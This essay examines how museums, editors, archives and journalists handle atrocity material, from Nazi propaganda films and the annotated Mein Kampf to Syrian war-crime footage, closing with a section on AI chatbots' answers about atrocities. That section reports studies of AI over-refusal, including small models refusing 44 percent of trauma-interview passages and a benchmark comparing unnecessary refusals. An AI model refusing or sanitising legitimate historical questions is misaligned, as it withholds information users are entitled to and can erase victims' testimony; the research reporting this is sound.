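Many of the reserved films are on YouTube without any introduction. Behn (2016), in *Vorbehaltsfilme*, thinks the internet has made the restrictions pointless and wants Germany to drop them. She argues that the restrictions give the films an aura of evil, though many are badly acted and very boring. Far-right groups share them despite the restrictions. Behn wants the films to be public, with excellent historical context, so that many more people can discuss them.

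Replying to the same objection in 2017, Siegmayer accepted that anyone who wants to see the films can, but pointed out that the online copies are pirated. The foundation did not want to "toss" sensitive material onto the open market without commentary, and wanted to keep its authority over how audiences interpret it. This is a good reason for the foundation not to publish *Jud Süß* without commentary, but it doesn't help someone who watches a pirated copy at home. That person needs the commentary more than a pupil in Wiesbaden who watches the film with a teacher.

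Siegmayer also doubted that the films could turn anyone into a Nazi or an antisemite today, but thought they would encourage people who already leaned that way. The Israeli historian Moshe Zimmermann has supported making them freely available, and has said that if *Jud Süß* did appeal to someone now, the fault would lie in that person's upbringing. Siegmayer agreed with his argument but still opposed making the films freely available. Her position makes sense if the rule is meant to stop sympathisers from showing the films to each other with approval, but those people are the least likely to be put off by copyright law.

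Behn's claim about the aura is plausible, since the experiments on warnings found some sign of a "forbidden fruit" effect. Her example is less convincing. When a Berlin cinema showed *Der alte und der junge König*, a 1935 film about the Prussian royal family, more than twice as many people came as the cinema could seat. But that film was no longer on the list, so the audience may have been interested in old films or in history.

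Behn's better point is that the 44 films still on the list are those whose propaganda is easiest to see. Others returned to cinemas and television after cuts, and she thinks these are more dangerous because viewers don't notice the remaining ideology. Siegmayer gave similar examples of Nazi-era films with antisemitism in the background, such as the comedy *Robert and Bertram*, in which the unpleasant characters are Jewish. If Behn is right, the rule requires an expert for films whose propaganda an alert viewer could recognize alone, and leaves people without help for the rest.

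Neither Behn nor Siegmayer has much evidence about how the films affect viewers now. Behn mentions a neo-Nazi in Felix Moeller's documentary *Verbotene Filme* who said his group showed *The Eternal Jew* to recruits. He said it hardly helped, because even sympathisers found it too exaggerated to take seriously. This is only one man's account, and a film can still influence viewers who find it unconvincing. British wartime audiences also found German war films unconvincing, but still came away impressed by the German army.

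At the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich, Johannes Hürter is studying all 44 films, including how audiences received them before and after 1945, and what should happen to the list. Another project, described in the database of the DFG, Germany's main research funder, may lead to "critical editions" of the Nazi-era films it studies. Commentary could then accompany the shot it concerns instead of coming an hour later, just as the printed edition of Hitler's book puts commentary beside the text.

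### The critical edition of "Mein Kampf"

Hitler wrote *Mein Kampf* between 1924 and 1926, much of the first volume in prison after his failed coup. It mixes his life story with his political programme. After the war the state of Bavaria acquired the copyright and used it to prevent new German printings, though people could legally own and sell old copies. The copyright ran out at the end of 2015, and in January 2016 the institute in Munich published a critical edition, with scholarly notes that explain the text, correct it and trace its sources.

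The Institute for Contemporary History's *Hitler, Mein Kampf. A Critical Edition* was meant to preempt publishers who might reprint the book with no notes or with approving ones. It puts what it calls a "framing" around the text, with an introduction to every chapter and more than 3,500 notes that identify people and events, define ideological terms, correct errors and show where ideas came from. It also follows events past 1933, which is beyond the usual scope of such an edition, so that readers can compare what Hitler wrote with what he did. The editors consulted specialists in fields as varied as human genetics and Japanese studies because Hitler had made claims about so many subjects.

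The edition fills two large volumes, with 1,948 pages in all. Hitler's text is on the right-hand pages, with its original page breaks. Explanatory notes are on the left-hand pages and below his text, and differences between the early printings are on the far right. The editors call this arrangement "encirclement". A magazine article about the edition, Umbach's *Mein Kampf* (2016), includes a picture of a page with notes on three sides of the text.

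For example, Hitler dates his move from Vienna to Munich to 1912, a year too early, and nothing in the passage would make an ordinary reader doubt it. The editors correct the year to 1913 and explain why he might have wanted to change it. He stayed in Vienna until after his 24th birthday, on 20 April 1913, when he received his father's inheritance, and the earlier date hides this. They add that Hitler gave false information especially often about his early life, which they call "planned mendacity". Their note on one wrong date therefore gives readers a reason to distrust his whole life story.

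A much more notorious passage needs a different kind of comment. In it, Hitler regretted that nobody had used poison gas on twelve or fifteen thousand Jews during the First World War. Readers don't need to be told that this is vile, but because they know about the gas chambers, they may take it for a plan. The editors judge that it included the possibility of mass murder but was not a call for the genocide of millions. Christian Hartmann, who led the project, told the Goethe-Institut in *Much was already mapped out* that the Nazis decided on mass murder only between June and December 1941, although the book contains the seeds of that decision. The editors correct the possible misreading even though this makes Hitler look slightly less guilty at the time he wrote the book.

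Some of the editors' corrections are open to dispute. They don't believe Hitler's claim that he worked on a building site in Vienna. *Hitler's Mein Kampf* (Schieder, 2017), a review by a historian of fascism, argues that the claim is probably true, because Hitler repeated it years later while comparing himself with Mussolini. The repetition is weak evidence, since people repeat their lies, and this one would have flattered him. Still, an editor who corrects thousands of statements will get some wrong, and a hostile reader can use even a few errors to dismiss the rest.

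### What the critics said

In his review, subtitled "An Edition—But For Whom?", Schieder argues that the general public needed plenty of explanation without burdensome research, while specialists needed careful work on the text and very little explanation. The editors tried to serve both. Hartmann told the Goethe-Institut that the edition was "for everyone", with a reader-friendly layout. Schieder found the volumes too heavy and the notes so scattered that he often had to search for the one he wanted.

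Schieder's more serious objection is that the edition keeps the original page breaks. Because Hitler's text is in its own block, a reader can read it straight through and ignore everything else. Schieder estimates that at least fifty left-hand pages have no more than three notes, mostly very short, and that at least ten have none. In about half of all cases there is nothing beneath the text either. An admirer of Hitler could therefore enjoy the book almost as if it were an original. Schieder would have reset the text in a different type, with fewer lines of Hitler on pages that needed more commentary.

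The layout probably makes little difference to such an admirer, who could buy an old copy instead. It matters more for a curious reader who has no settled views and is getting tired. On a page without notes, that reader may assume Hitler's statements are correct, when the editors may only have had nothing specific to add. Schieder's design would have made the commentary harder to skip.

Others objected to how grand the books looked. Umbach reports that Raphael Gross, who directed an institute for Jewish history in Leipzig, thought the monumental format reproduced the pathos of Hitler's own rhetoric. The volumes have grey linen covers, and their layout reminded Umbach of editions of great works, even the Bible. The editors had mentioned early printings of the Talmud as a model, which Schieder thought extremely dubious for this of all books. The historian Peter Longerich, a biographer of Hitler,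 would have preferred a plain volume at the end of the existing series of Hitler's speeches from the editors' institute. Buyers would then have had a useful indication of the book's importance before they opened it.

Umbach nonetheless defends the edition. She points out that other Nazi material, such as Goebbels's speeches and the cartoons in the newspaper *Der Stürmer*, is much more likely to rouse people than this long-winded book. She values the notes because they show how ordinary many of the book's ideas were. Hitler borrowed from conservative, liberal and even socialist writers, and modelled the story of his conflict with his father on the composer Richard Wagner's autobiographical writings. Readers can see how respectable opinions about national greatness developed into a programme of war and murder.

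Schieder criticizes this part of the commentary most. He complains that the editors keep finding passages "reminiscent" of other books without showing that Hitler had read them. In one note they compare Hitler's imagery with that of a fourth-century Syrian religious teacher. If Schieder is right, many notes don't establish where Hitler got an idea. They can still show that other people had held it, and that is almost enough to support Umbach's argument, at least where the parallels come from Hitler's own time.

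Longerich's criticism applies to annotation in general. In Mund's interview *'There was a hype created around 'Mein Kampf''* (2017), he said that footnotes can't offer a "counter-narrative", because the commentator has to follow the author from one sentence to the next. His example is the Vienna art academy, which rejected Hitler in 1907 and 1908. Hitler left out the second rejection. According to Longerich, Hitler then collapsed and disappeared into hostels for homeless men. In *Mein Kampf* he avoids these years by writing about the city, its Jews and social democracy. An editor who checks each statement about Vienna stays on the subjects that Hitler chose in order to hide his failure. Longerich thinks the edition doesn't make this evasion clear enough to readers.

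He accepted that the editors could hardly have worked differently, since people expected very thorough notes. A longer chapter introduction could perhaps tell the story of the hostels before readers reach Hitler's version. But even a good introduction is only a few pages long, and Hitler's account then continues for hundreds.

Some Holocaust survivors never wanted to see the book again. Hartmann said their criticism had to be taken seriously, but asked what the alternative would have been once the copyright had expired. What happened in Germany partly supports him. The first 4,000 copies of the critical edition sold out within days, and by January 2017 the institute had sold more than 80,000. Longerich said that the edition had taken over the market and that the dubious reprints people had feared did not appear. In Italy, by contrast, Schieder found six different editions on the tables of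 the larger bookshops, all reprints of a 1934 translation. Publishers in Germany may also have been afraid of prosecution, so the critical edition might not be the only reason the reprints didn't appear there.

The printed edition did not compete with the free copies on the internet. In July 2022 the institute put the whole edition online for free, so people who search for the text can now find it with the notes. The Murnau Foundation has not done the same for *Jud Süß*, although an annotated version would address much of Behn's criticism.

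### An exhibition about "Jud Süß" in Stuttgart

A museum has more freedom than an editor because it doesn't have to present the material in the propagandist's order. From December 2007 to August 2008, the Haus der Geschichte Baden-Württemberg, a museum of regional history in Stuttgart, held a special exhibition on the film *Jud Süß*, intended especially for school classes. It covered the film's methods and how Goebbels misused cinema, according to the catalogue entry for the museum's teaching guide, *Jud Süss* (Trümner and Grupp, 2008).

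The guide shows how teachers could analyse the film with a class. In *»Jud Süß«*, the part for younger secondary pupils, Trümner has them work out the plot from stills and then study particular scenes. A still has no music and no next shot, so pupils can ask why an actor stands where he does without getting caught up in the story. Another worksheet is about human dignity and how people are robbed of it. Pupils who have done these exercises see that Harlan's pictures were made for a purpose, which is hard to do while watching a scene.

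Trümner also suggests two to four lessons of preparation and follow-up. One topic is the historical Oppenheimer, which Longerich would probably approve of. Pupils who know what happened to the real man can compare his story with the film instead of relying on a list of its errors. For the same lessons, the guide includes *The Ugly Duckling* as a tale about outsiders. It may be too gentle, because the duckling's troubles end when he turns out to be a swan, whereas Oppenheimer was killed. Outsiders should also be treated decently without having to turn out to be something else.

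The exhibition shows the film in pieces, which takes away much of its force. Visitors could leave understanding Harlan's tricks well but with little idea why millions of people enjoyed the film. A class that studied the stills first and then attended a full screening would learn both, although few schools have that much time for one film.

### Whether commentary weakens propaganda

The people who run these programmes assume that commentary makes propaganda less persuasive. Christiane von Wahlert, the foundation's director, says that watching and discussing *Jud Süß* helps students recognise the patterns of propaganda. The City of Wiesbaden's *NS propaganda films* lists critical media education and the prevention of antisemitism as the aims of the city's screenings. Neither the city nor the foundation backs these statements with a comparison of what pupils believed before and after the screenings.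 Hoppe's history covers how institutions and the public argued about the films, and leaves open how much the films influence people.

The available accounts of how audiences react are anecdotes. The pupils from the Franco-German school said after the screening that they fully supported the restrictions on the film. They may have meant it, but they were talking to the adults who had organised the event. A university teacher in the United States writes in The Forward's *Shadow of 'Jud Suss'* that students who usually left class chatting were subdued and even drained after watching the film. Their reaction suggests that it disturbed them, which Goebbels would not have wanted, but we can't tell whether they would have reacted differently without a teacher.

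The effect of commentary is hard to test properly because the conditions for reserved films rule out the most useful comparison group, pupils who see *Jud Süß* without any. Researchers could still question half of a class just before the discussion and the other half just after it. If both halves gave the same answers about Jews and about the real Oppenheimer, the discussion would have added little to the introduction. The researchers would need to ask again some weeks later, since pupils might remember a vivid scene for longer than a speaker's explanation of it.

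Until someone does this, we can more safely expect commentary to improve what people know than to change what they feel. The experiment at the Houston museum found clear gains in pupils' historical knowledge but none in their readiness to stand up for victims. Someone who reads the note on Hitler's move to Munich can learn that the date is false, whatever they think of him, but adults with firm opinions may not learn even that much. Siegmayer remembered an older man at one of the foundation's screenings who said after the film that the Nazi era's war films were not propaganda and asked the foundation to show more of them. A woman jumped up, contradicted him angrily and walked out during the discussion.

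## Preserving evidence without publishing it

Keeping an item, letting someone consult it and showing it to the public are separate decisions, and archives and documentation projects depend on that separation. This is why the Murnau Foundation can restore antisemitic films with public money and still refuse to release them without a speaker. An investigator may need to study a video of a killing frame by frame, and a woman may need to know whether her brother is in it, but neither needs the video to be public.

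Restricting access to a file is also easier to reverse than destroying or publishing it. An archivist who has kept a file closed can open it ten years later, when the witnesses are safe or the trial is over. Nobody can restore a file after the last copy is gone, or retrieve a picture that strangers have downloaded. When archivists are unsure about graphic material, keeping it and restricting access is therefore usually safest.

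### Who may see what

Under tiered access, an archive opens different material to different groups of users, on different conditions. The USC Shoah Foundation in Los Angeles does this with its Visual History Archive of video interviews, most of them with Holocaust survivors and witnesses. About ten percent of the archive is on the public internet, according to the foundation's *Online Access*, and anyone can search the descriptions of the rest. To watch everything, people have to use an access site, such as the library of Florida Atlantic University (FAU), whose rules appear in FAU Libraries' *Visual History Archive (VHA) Information*.

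| User | What they can get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone online | Descriptions of all interviews, and about a tenth of the interviews | Adults, or over-13s with a parent's consent; no copying |
| The public at FAU | All of the more than 58,000 interviews | Must be in the library |
| FAU students and staff | All interviews | Current enrolment or employment |
| Witnesses and their families | A copy of the testimony | Must be the witness or a relative |
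| Film-makers and educators | Copies for their work | A licence; footage costs $100 per interview in low resolution, or $100 per tape in high resolution |

The foundation's conditions depend on where people are, which institution they belong to and what they want to do with the recording, not on how graphic the interview is. Someone who wants to mock a survivor can still watch the interview in a library, but will find it harder to leave with a clip. The conditions also make access harder for honest users who live far from any access site.

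The index is more open than the recordings. It includes the names of nearly two million people whom the witnesses mention, so before arranging to watch a recording, a granddaughter can discover that someone spoke about her family. But most of those people probably never agreed to be listed.

The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC) blacks out details that would identify vulnerable people before it releases documents, instead of limiting who can read them. It recovered documents from the time of Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in December 2024, and has put some of them in a free public archive because, in its view, they "belong to the Syrian people". SJAC has also used the documents to support criminal trials and to help families look for missing relatives, which often requires the names to be visible. Its full database holds nearly two million videos, interviews and documents,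 and SJAC answers requests for data from legal authorities.

Redaction is a sensible choice when an archive can't know who is reading, but it is easy to do badly. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a set of standards from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "mosaic effect", in which someone identifies a person by combining data sets that each look harmless. A document without the prisoner's name may still give his village, his age and the date of his arrest, which would be enough for his neighbours to identify him.

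When relatives ask an archive to remove material, an archivist who separates the three decisions can do more than agree or refuse. Suppose a son finds his late mother's interview online and can't bear the thought of strangers watching her describe a rape. The archivist could take it off the public internet but keep it at the access sites, or close it for some years. Destroying the recording would override his mother's choice to testify. A family that finds a photograph of a murdered relative has a stronger case, because the relative never agreed to the picture. The archive should normally take the photograph down, but destroying the file might destroy proof of the murder.

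The protocol tells organisations to write their rules on keeping and deleting data before they collect any. They should also log what they delete, who deleted it, when and why, because an unexplained gap can cause serious problems in court. Some laws limit how long organisations may hold personal data, so they can't always keep everything for ever.

### One video, from collection to release

The Syrian Archive's published methods and the Berkeley Protocol together give a good idea of how a documentation project might handle a single video. Suppose a man in Idlib, in north-west Syria, posts two minutes of phone video on YouTube just after an air strike on a clinic. It shows the damaged building, two bodies on the pavement and a nurse whose face is easy to recognise.

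An investigator who follows the protocol first asks whether the video seems relevant and reliable, is safe to download, and is likely to disappear. Graphic material that could prove a crime is among the most likely to disappear, so the investigator should save this video before finishing the other checks. But the protocol also tells investigators to collect only what they need for a stated purpose, and it generally recommends choosing items by hand over copying in bulk.

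The Syrian Archive puts more weight on saving material. It copies videos from thousands of sources to its own servers before even basic verification. By its own count, it has preserved 3,578,591 videos and verified 8,249 of them, about one in 430. If its staff had verified each video before copying it, they would probably have lost many of them. The drawback is that the archive holds millions of videos of people in terrible situations, most of which nobody there can have looked at closely. A data audit found that it would take 40 years to watch all the footage, according to Exposing the Invisible's *Investigating Visual Media Conflict and Power*.

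Along with the clinic video itself, the investigator needs to save the web address, the page's source code and a dated screenshot of the whole page, which the protocol sets as the minimum for use in court. It also recommends saving the comments, any data about the upload, the name of the person who made the copy, and a hash, which is a string of characters that software calculates from a file. Even a slight change to the file produces a different hash, so a court can check that the video is the one the project saved.

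The Syrian Archive calculates two kinds of hash for every file and uses an outside partner to record the time. This makes it harder for a defence lawyer to argue that the staff altered a video later and backdated it. But a hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the project saved it, so a video that was misleading when someone posted it would still pass.

Once the investigator has the file, one copy should stay untouched as evidence, and any analysis should use other copies. The protocol cites experts' advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one of them in a different place. Staff should also recalculate the hashes of a random sample of files from time to time, since stored files decay. The project needs a clear policy on which staff can open which files. Under a strict policy, only the people investigating the clinic could open this one.

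To verify the video, staff at the Syrian Archive would check its source, place and date. They would ask whether the man's earlier posts were reliable and came from the same area. Staff check the place by comparing buildings, hills and minarets with satellite pictures, and people's accents with regional dialects. They check the date against news and human rights reports on the same attack, and can sometimes work out the time of day from the shadows. For air strikes, they also check whether observers saw aircraft nearby.

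Usually they can identify only the person who uploaded a video. The man in Idlib may have received it from a friend who was at the clinic, in which case he couldn't tell an investigator what happened just before the recording began.

Nobody could have asked the nurse for permission before the video disappeared, so a project can't make consent a condition of saving it. The protocol requires consent later, during analysis, when investigators should include information that identifies someone only if that person has agreed and the investigation needs it. The man chose to make the video public, but he couldn't make that choice for the nurse, and an armed group might punish her for treating its enemies. The two dead people can't consent, so the project would have to look for their families.

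The last decision is what to publish. The Syrian Archive describes its final review as a check for accuracy. A project also has to check for risk, because an accurate video may put the nurse in more danger than a mislabelled one. The protocol also says that investigators may need to avoid showing the full extent of the suffering unnecessarily. This is close to the necessity rule that the museum in Washington gives teachers.

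If the project wants to show that an air strike hit a clinic, it could publish a still of the damaged building, a satellite picture of the same street and a written account of the deaths. It should say that it is withholding the rest of the video and explain why. A prosecutor or a family who thought they knew one of the dead could still ask for the complete file.

### Videos that disappeared from YouTube

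In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find and remove extremist videos. Hadi al-Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, told The New Arab that about 180 channels connected with Syria had closed since that June. His group had persuaded YouTube to restore about 20 of them, containing about 400,000 videos, but it was still unclear whether another 150,000 or so would be restored. He compared the situation to writing Syrians' memories "in a third party's book".

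According to the Taipei Times (2020), the Syrian Archive found in May 2020 that more than 350,000 videos had disappeared from YouTube, up from 200,000 a year earlier. A researcher at the archive said that the rate of removal had "roughly doubled" since the start of the year, from 13 to 20 percent, although that is an increase of about half. By March 2021 the group had helped to restore more than 650,000 videos, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, but this was a fraction of what YouTube had deleted. *The “Image-as-Forensic-Evidence” Economy in the Post-2011 Syrian Conflict* (Andén-Papadopoulos, 2020) puts the number of Syria-related videos on YouTube at more than four million.

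These figures don't measure how much evidence is permanently lost. The Syrian Archive estimates removals with a program that checks monthly whether the posts it has copied are still online, so it still has the videos it counts as missing. Nobody can count the videos that disappeared before anyone copied them. People also delete their own videos, sometimes for safety, so YouTube may not have removed every missing video.

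Losing even a few videos can matter. EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools* reports that the International Criminal Court used videos the Syrian Archive had found on social media when it prepared an arrest warrant over killings in Libya. Some videographers in Syria had lost their original footage along with their phones and cameras, so a closed YouTube channel might have held the only copy.

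YouTube has good reasons to remove the Islamic State's recruitment films from public view. But a film that exposes a killing can contain the same pictures as one that glorifies it, so software that looks for violence or flags will easily confuse them. YouTube deleted the account of Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, a group of activists who documented the Islamic State's abuses, and later restored it with the Syrian Archive's help.

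The greater problem is that a platform's deletion can settle all three decisions at once. When YouTube takes down a video because it is too violent for the public, investigators and families lose access too, and the video may eventually be lost. The company could avoid much of this harm by keeping a closed copy for a fixed time and letting courts apply for it.

Mnemonic, the Syrian Archive's parent organisation, wants platforms to preserve videos they remove, but not all of them. Syrian security forces tortured people for their Facebook passwords, and a permanent store of footage showing protesters' faces would be valuable to such a government. Mnemonic has asked platforms to state how long they hold removed videos and to give the International Criminal Court and the United Nations a practical way to request them.

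### Photographs of Syria's dead detainees

In 2013 a Syrian military photographer code-named "Caesar" smuggled tens of thousands of photographs out of the country. Many showed the bodies of people who had died in government custody. Officials had ordered these perpetrator photographs for their own records. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the authorities used pictures like these to produce death certificates without letting families see the bodies, and most of the certificates gave a false cause of death, such as "cardiac arrest". Assad's government denied that Caesar's photographs were valid.

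To identify the dead, researchers compared scars and tattoos with families' descriptions, and numbers on the bodies with the names of the files. They also talked to former prisoners who had shared cells with the victims. They identified 27 people this way, but didn't consider even these to be forensic identifications. The photographs have since helped prove torture in a case that ended with a conviction in Frankfurt in June 2025, according to Opinio Juris' *Lessons from and for Syria* (2025).

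In December 2025, ICIJ, the German broadcaster NDR and other news organisations reported on a later and larger set under the name "Damascus Dossier". It contains 33,000 photographs of more than 10,200 detainees who died between 2015 and December 2024, according to ICIJ's *Inside the Damascus Dossier*. The head of the military police unit in Damascus that had kept the photographs leaked them. He told NDR he was doing so because people had a right to certain facts: "Dead people, their families have to know where they are."

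The news organisations published their reports but not the tens of thousands of photographs and death certificates. Journalists analysed a sample of more than 540 photographs and described what it showed. The Irish Times' *Syria's disappeared* (2025) reports that nearly half of the bodies were naked and about three-quarters showed signs of starvation. Two-thirds showed physical harm. ICIJ's *An archive of death* adds that more than half had injuries to the face, head or neck, most often from blunt force. Readers could learn how these people had died without seeing the photographs, although they had to trust the journalists' counts.

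Families needed information about their own relatives, which statistics couldn't provide. ICIJ says it compiled the names of more than 1,500 people who had been arrested or had died in detention, and that NDR passed names to the UN's institution for missing people in Syria and to other bodies that could help relatives. Some of the journalists also gave families evidence that a relative was dead. German prosecutors received the photographs separately. Even if every name on ICIJ's list belonged to someone in the pictures, the great majority of the dead would still be unnamed.

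Despite this restraint, the project angered many relatives before any report appeared. The news organisations had advertised it a day ahead without making clear what they would publish. Wafa Moustafa, an activist whose father disappeared into the regime's custody in 2013, asked in a video whether they were about to release death certificates. She said there were families who would "not sleep until tomorrow", according to New Lines Magazine's *How the Damascus Dossier Investigation Failed Families of Syria’s Forcibly Disappeared*. Daraj, a media outlet that took part in the project, acknowledges in *Between Revealing the Truth and Safeguarding the Dignity of Victims* that survivors and families also objected to the promotional poster, partly over privacy.

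The journalists were right not to publish the photographs, but they handled the announcement badly. They could hardly have contacted every family in advance, since they didn't know who most of the dead were. But they could have used the poster to say from the start that they would not release the pictures or certificates, and to tell relatives where to ask for information.

Some relatives had already waited far too long. A critic in The New Arab's *Damascus Dossier details mass prison killings, outrages families of Syrian detainees* complained that official bodies had published no information for a year, and wanted them to give families the basic facts before investigating every detail. Waiting until an identification is certain may spare a family a terrible mistake, but it may also leave many others searching for people who are dead.

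An opinion article in Syria Direct goes further and argues for publishing videos of victims, or at least stills from the videos, so that relatives can recognise the victims. Under its proposed rules, an institution could withhold a video because of danger only if it showed that the risk outweighed the value of identification. Withholding a video because of a trial would require an active case, not just a vague reference to a future one, and the restriction would have to end after a set time.

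This is a good answer to officials who cite "evidence" as a reason to tell families nothing, but a less persuasive case for open publication. The dedicated website the article suggests would let a mother find her son. It would also let his children and the men who killed him see the same pictures, which would be public before she could object.

Consultation seems better for most families than either publication or secrecy. A relative could give a trained member of staff the missing man's age, height, scars and date of arrest. The staff member would search the files and, if they found a likely match, offer to show a picture of only the face. Relatives who wanted to see more could ask. The search would be slow with more than 10,000 bodies. Starvation or injuries may also have made some faces unrecognizable, so some families would need DNA tests on remains. But consultation would at least let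 a mother find out what happened to her son without making his body public.

### Protecting the people who look

The journalists who counted these injuries had to look at the bodies one after another. People who do such work can develop secondary trauma, which is psychological harm from repeated exposure to other people's suffering. Investigators often can't skip graphic material the way museum visitors can after reading a warning.

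The Berkeley Protocol advises investigators to know how they and their teammates normally sleep, eat and work, so that they notice changes. The protocol suggests working in pairs, partly because people may not recognise or admit that they are struggling. To reduce exposure, investigators should turn off the sound when they first open a video, keep the picture small, and cover the violent part while studying what surrounds it. They should also label graphic files, warn colleagues before sharing one, take breaks, and avoid working alone or late at night. Managers should set aside time for regular conversations about the work.

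Most of this is sensible and easy to do, but the protocol doesn't cite trials of it. Psychologists have tested a few related methods on content moderators, the people who check posts for social media companies. Facebook, for example, lets its moderators blur pictures or turn them grey. This seems likely to help, because colour tends to make pictures more emotionally arousing and a blur hides wounds and faces.

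Early results were mixed. In a 2019 trial that Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) review, real moderators worked with normal pictures for two weeks and then with grey or blurred ones for another two. The 76 who switched to grey reported more positive feelings afterwards, while the 37 who switched to blurred reported fewer and found the blur frustrating. Neither change reduced negative feelings. All the moderators saw the normal pictures first, so they could probably guess which version was supposed to make them feel better.

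Lewitzka, Takarangi and their colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 309 people to see normal, grey or blurred pictures. Participants judged whether each of 32 pictures broke Facebook's rules. Twenty-four of the pictures showed disturbing subjects such as torture and dead bodies. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came to mind involuntarily.

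All three groups felt worse after the task, by about the same amount. Neither greying nor blurring the pictures reduced anxiety, bad mood or unwanted memories. The people who saw blurred pictures had the most unwanted memories, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This group also reported trying hard to imagine the hidden details, which may be why the blur didn't protect them.

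In a second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the pictures. Only 14 percent chose blurred pictures and 16 percent grey ones, and those who did were no better off than the rest. This is weaker evidence, because people who expected to be upset may have been more likely to choose a filter.

The blur in these experiments was light because participants had to see what was in the pictures. A heavier blur might protect people better, but an investigator trying to tell a burn from a bruise couldn't use it. The first experiment took about 35 minutes on average, so it can't show how a filter affects someone who does this work for years. In an earlier study using a mock moderation task, people who could adjust the blur with a slider reported more positive feelings than those who saw unblurred pictures, so giving staff control over how much they see may help.

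Another popular tip, found on several websites, is to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass between yourself and the screen. *No evidence of protection* (2026) describes a test of this with 202 people in a similar simulation, and reports that it didn't protect them either. When researchers showed experienced moderators pictures of baby animals during their breaks, the pictures made them more stressed.

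Managers would probably do more good by reducing the number of graphic files each person has to open. The Syrian Archive uses software that detects objects such as cluster munitions, so an investigator can start with the videos that probably show them. Hashes let staff find exact copies of a video they have already examined. If the first person to watch a video of a killing notes what appears and at which second, a colleague who needs only a lorry's number plate can go straight to that frame without watching the killing.

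## How AI assistants answer questions about atrocities

Some people who never visit a museum or an archive now ask chatbots about atrocities. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 people per country, 18.6 percent of respondents in the United States and 12.7 percent in Germany said they had used a chatbot to get information about the Holocaust. Mykola Makhortykh of the University of Bern, who ran the survey with Victoria Vziatysheva, gives these figures in the German newspaper Politik & Kultur. The figures don't show how often people ask or whether they check the answers elsewhere.

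Makhortykh worries that because a chatbot answers the question itself, whereas a search engine sends people to other websites, users can ignore any links the chatbot provides. *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that ChatGPT referred far more visitors to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's online encyclopedia in the first nine months of 2025 than a year earlier. But the museum can't count the people who were satisfied with ChatGPT's summary and didn't visit the site.

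### Four faults

Suppose a student asks how the Germans killed the Jews of Kyiv at Babi Yar. A plain answer would be that SS men and police, with local helpers, shot about 33,000 people in a ravine over two days in September 1941. An assistant might instead refuse because the subject is violent. It might sanitise the answer, for example by saying that many Jews "lost their lives during the occupation", which leaves out both the shooting and the killers. It might moralise by adding a sentence that condemns the massacre or draws a lesson from it without adding information. Or it might invent details, such as a quotation from a witness who never existed.

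One answer can have several of these faults, and a developer who reduces one may increase another. An assistant that never refuses will answer more questions on subjects its training barely covered, and will probably invent more details. An assistant trained to be gentle with upset users may start to sanitise its descriptions of atrocities. A single score for quality or safety would hide such changes.

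The faults also differ in how easily users notice them. The student can see a refusal and look elsewhere, and can skip a moral at the end of an answer. But only someone who already knows the history will spot a missing fact or a false quotation, so sanitising and inventing are probably the more harmful faults.

Researchers have tested for all four, although many of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024 that developers have since replaced. Results from those older models are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does now.

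### Refusing

The highest refusal rate comes from a study of gun violence in the United States. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 21 Black men treated for violent injuries at a Washington-area hospital. They cut most of the transcripts into roughly paragraph-length passages and asked two small Llama models that Meta released in 2024 to list the themes. On average, the models refused 44 percent of the requests, often on the grounds that the passage was too graphic.

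Someone who sends a single passage can see that the model has refused it. When a program combines the answers to hundreds of passages, the refused ones drop out, and the final list of themes may omit the worst of what the men went through. Zhu and colleagues call this "narrative erasure". They used small models that could run on the university's own computers to keep the interviews confidential. An archive of genocide testimony might choose a small model for the same reason and lose the same sort of passage.

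Larger models refuse much less. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used an AI system to write harmless questions that sound risky, drawing on Wikipedia and covering topics that included historical violence. It also tested the models on requests for harmful content, such as help with a crime, and used another AI model to judge the answers. The first two models in the table date from 2024.

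| Model | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 67.8% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 68.0% |
| Claude 4.5 | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 55.5% |

Deniz and colleagues tested 24 models and found that those more cautious about harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. They conclude that models don't consistently distinguish harmful intent from innocent questions in similar words. That seems right as a general tendency, but a developer can avoid most of the unnecessary refusals without giving up much safety. Claude 3.5 refused almost a third of the harmless questions, while Claude 4.5 refused about 3 percent and was only a little less safe. Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored above 90 percent both on safety and on answering harmless questions.

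These percentages don't measure how often an assistant refuses questions about Treblinka. The test covers many topics besides historical violence, and the researchers preferred questions on which models disagreed, so the models should do better on ordinary ones. Developers have since released newer models.

Language can affect refusals too. In tests from 2023, Google's chatbot Bard left more questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine unanswered when asked in Russian than when asked in English or Ukrainian, apparently because of its safeguards. Image generators have been much stricter than chatbots. According to Computer Weekly's *Researchers say AI fails to describe complexities of Holocaust*, OpenAI's DALL-E would produce little more than images of a wreath, elderly hands and a barbed wire fence.

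Outsiders can't easily find out why an assistant refuses, because the large developers don't publish the filters and training data that put their rules into practice. Todd Presner's research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, which contributed to the white paper by Lee and colleagues, argues that the safeguards exist mainly to protect the companies from legal liability. That might explain some refusals, especially of pictures, but the group offers no evidence about the companies' motives. A developer that cared only about the victims' dignity might also block such pictures.

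### Sanitising

Assistants seem to soften history much more often than they deny it. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, including genocides, wars and territorial disputes. For each event, they wrote a short account based on mainstream scholarship and another based on a distortion that a government or political movement had promoted. They asked five small and mid-sized models to write about every event in 11 formats, from a textbook passage to a social media post. Three other AI models judged which account each text resembled more.

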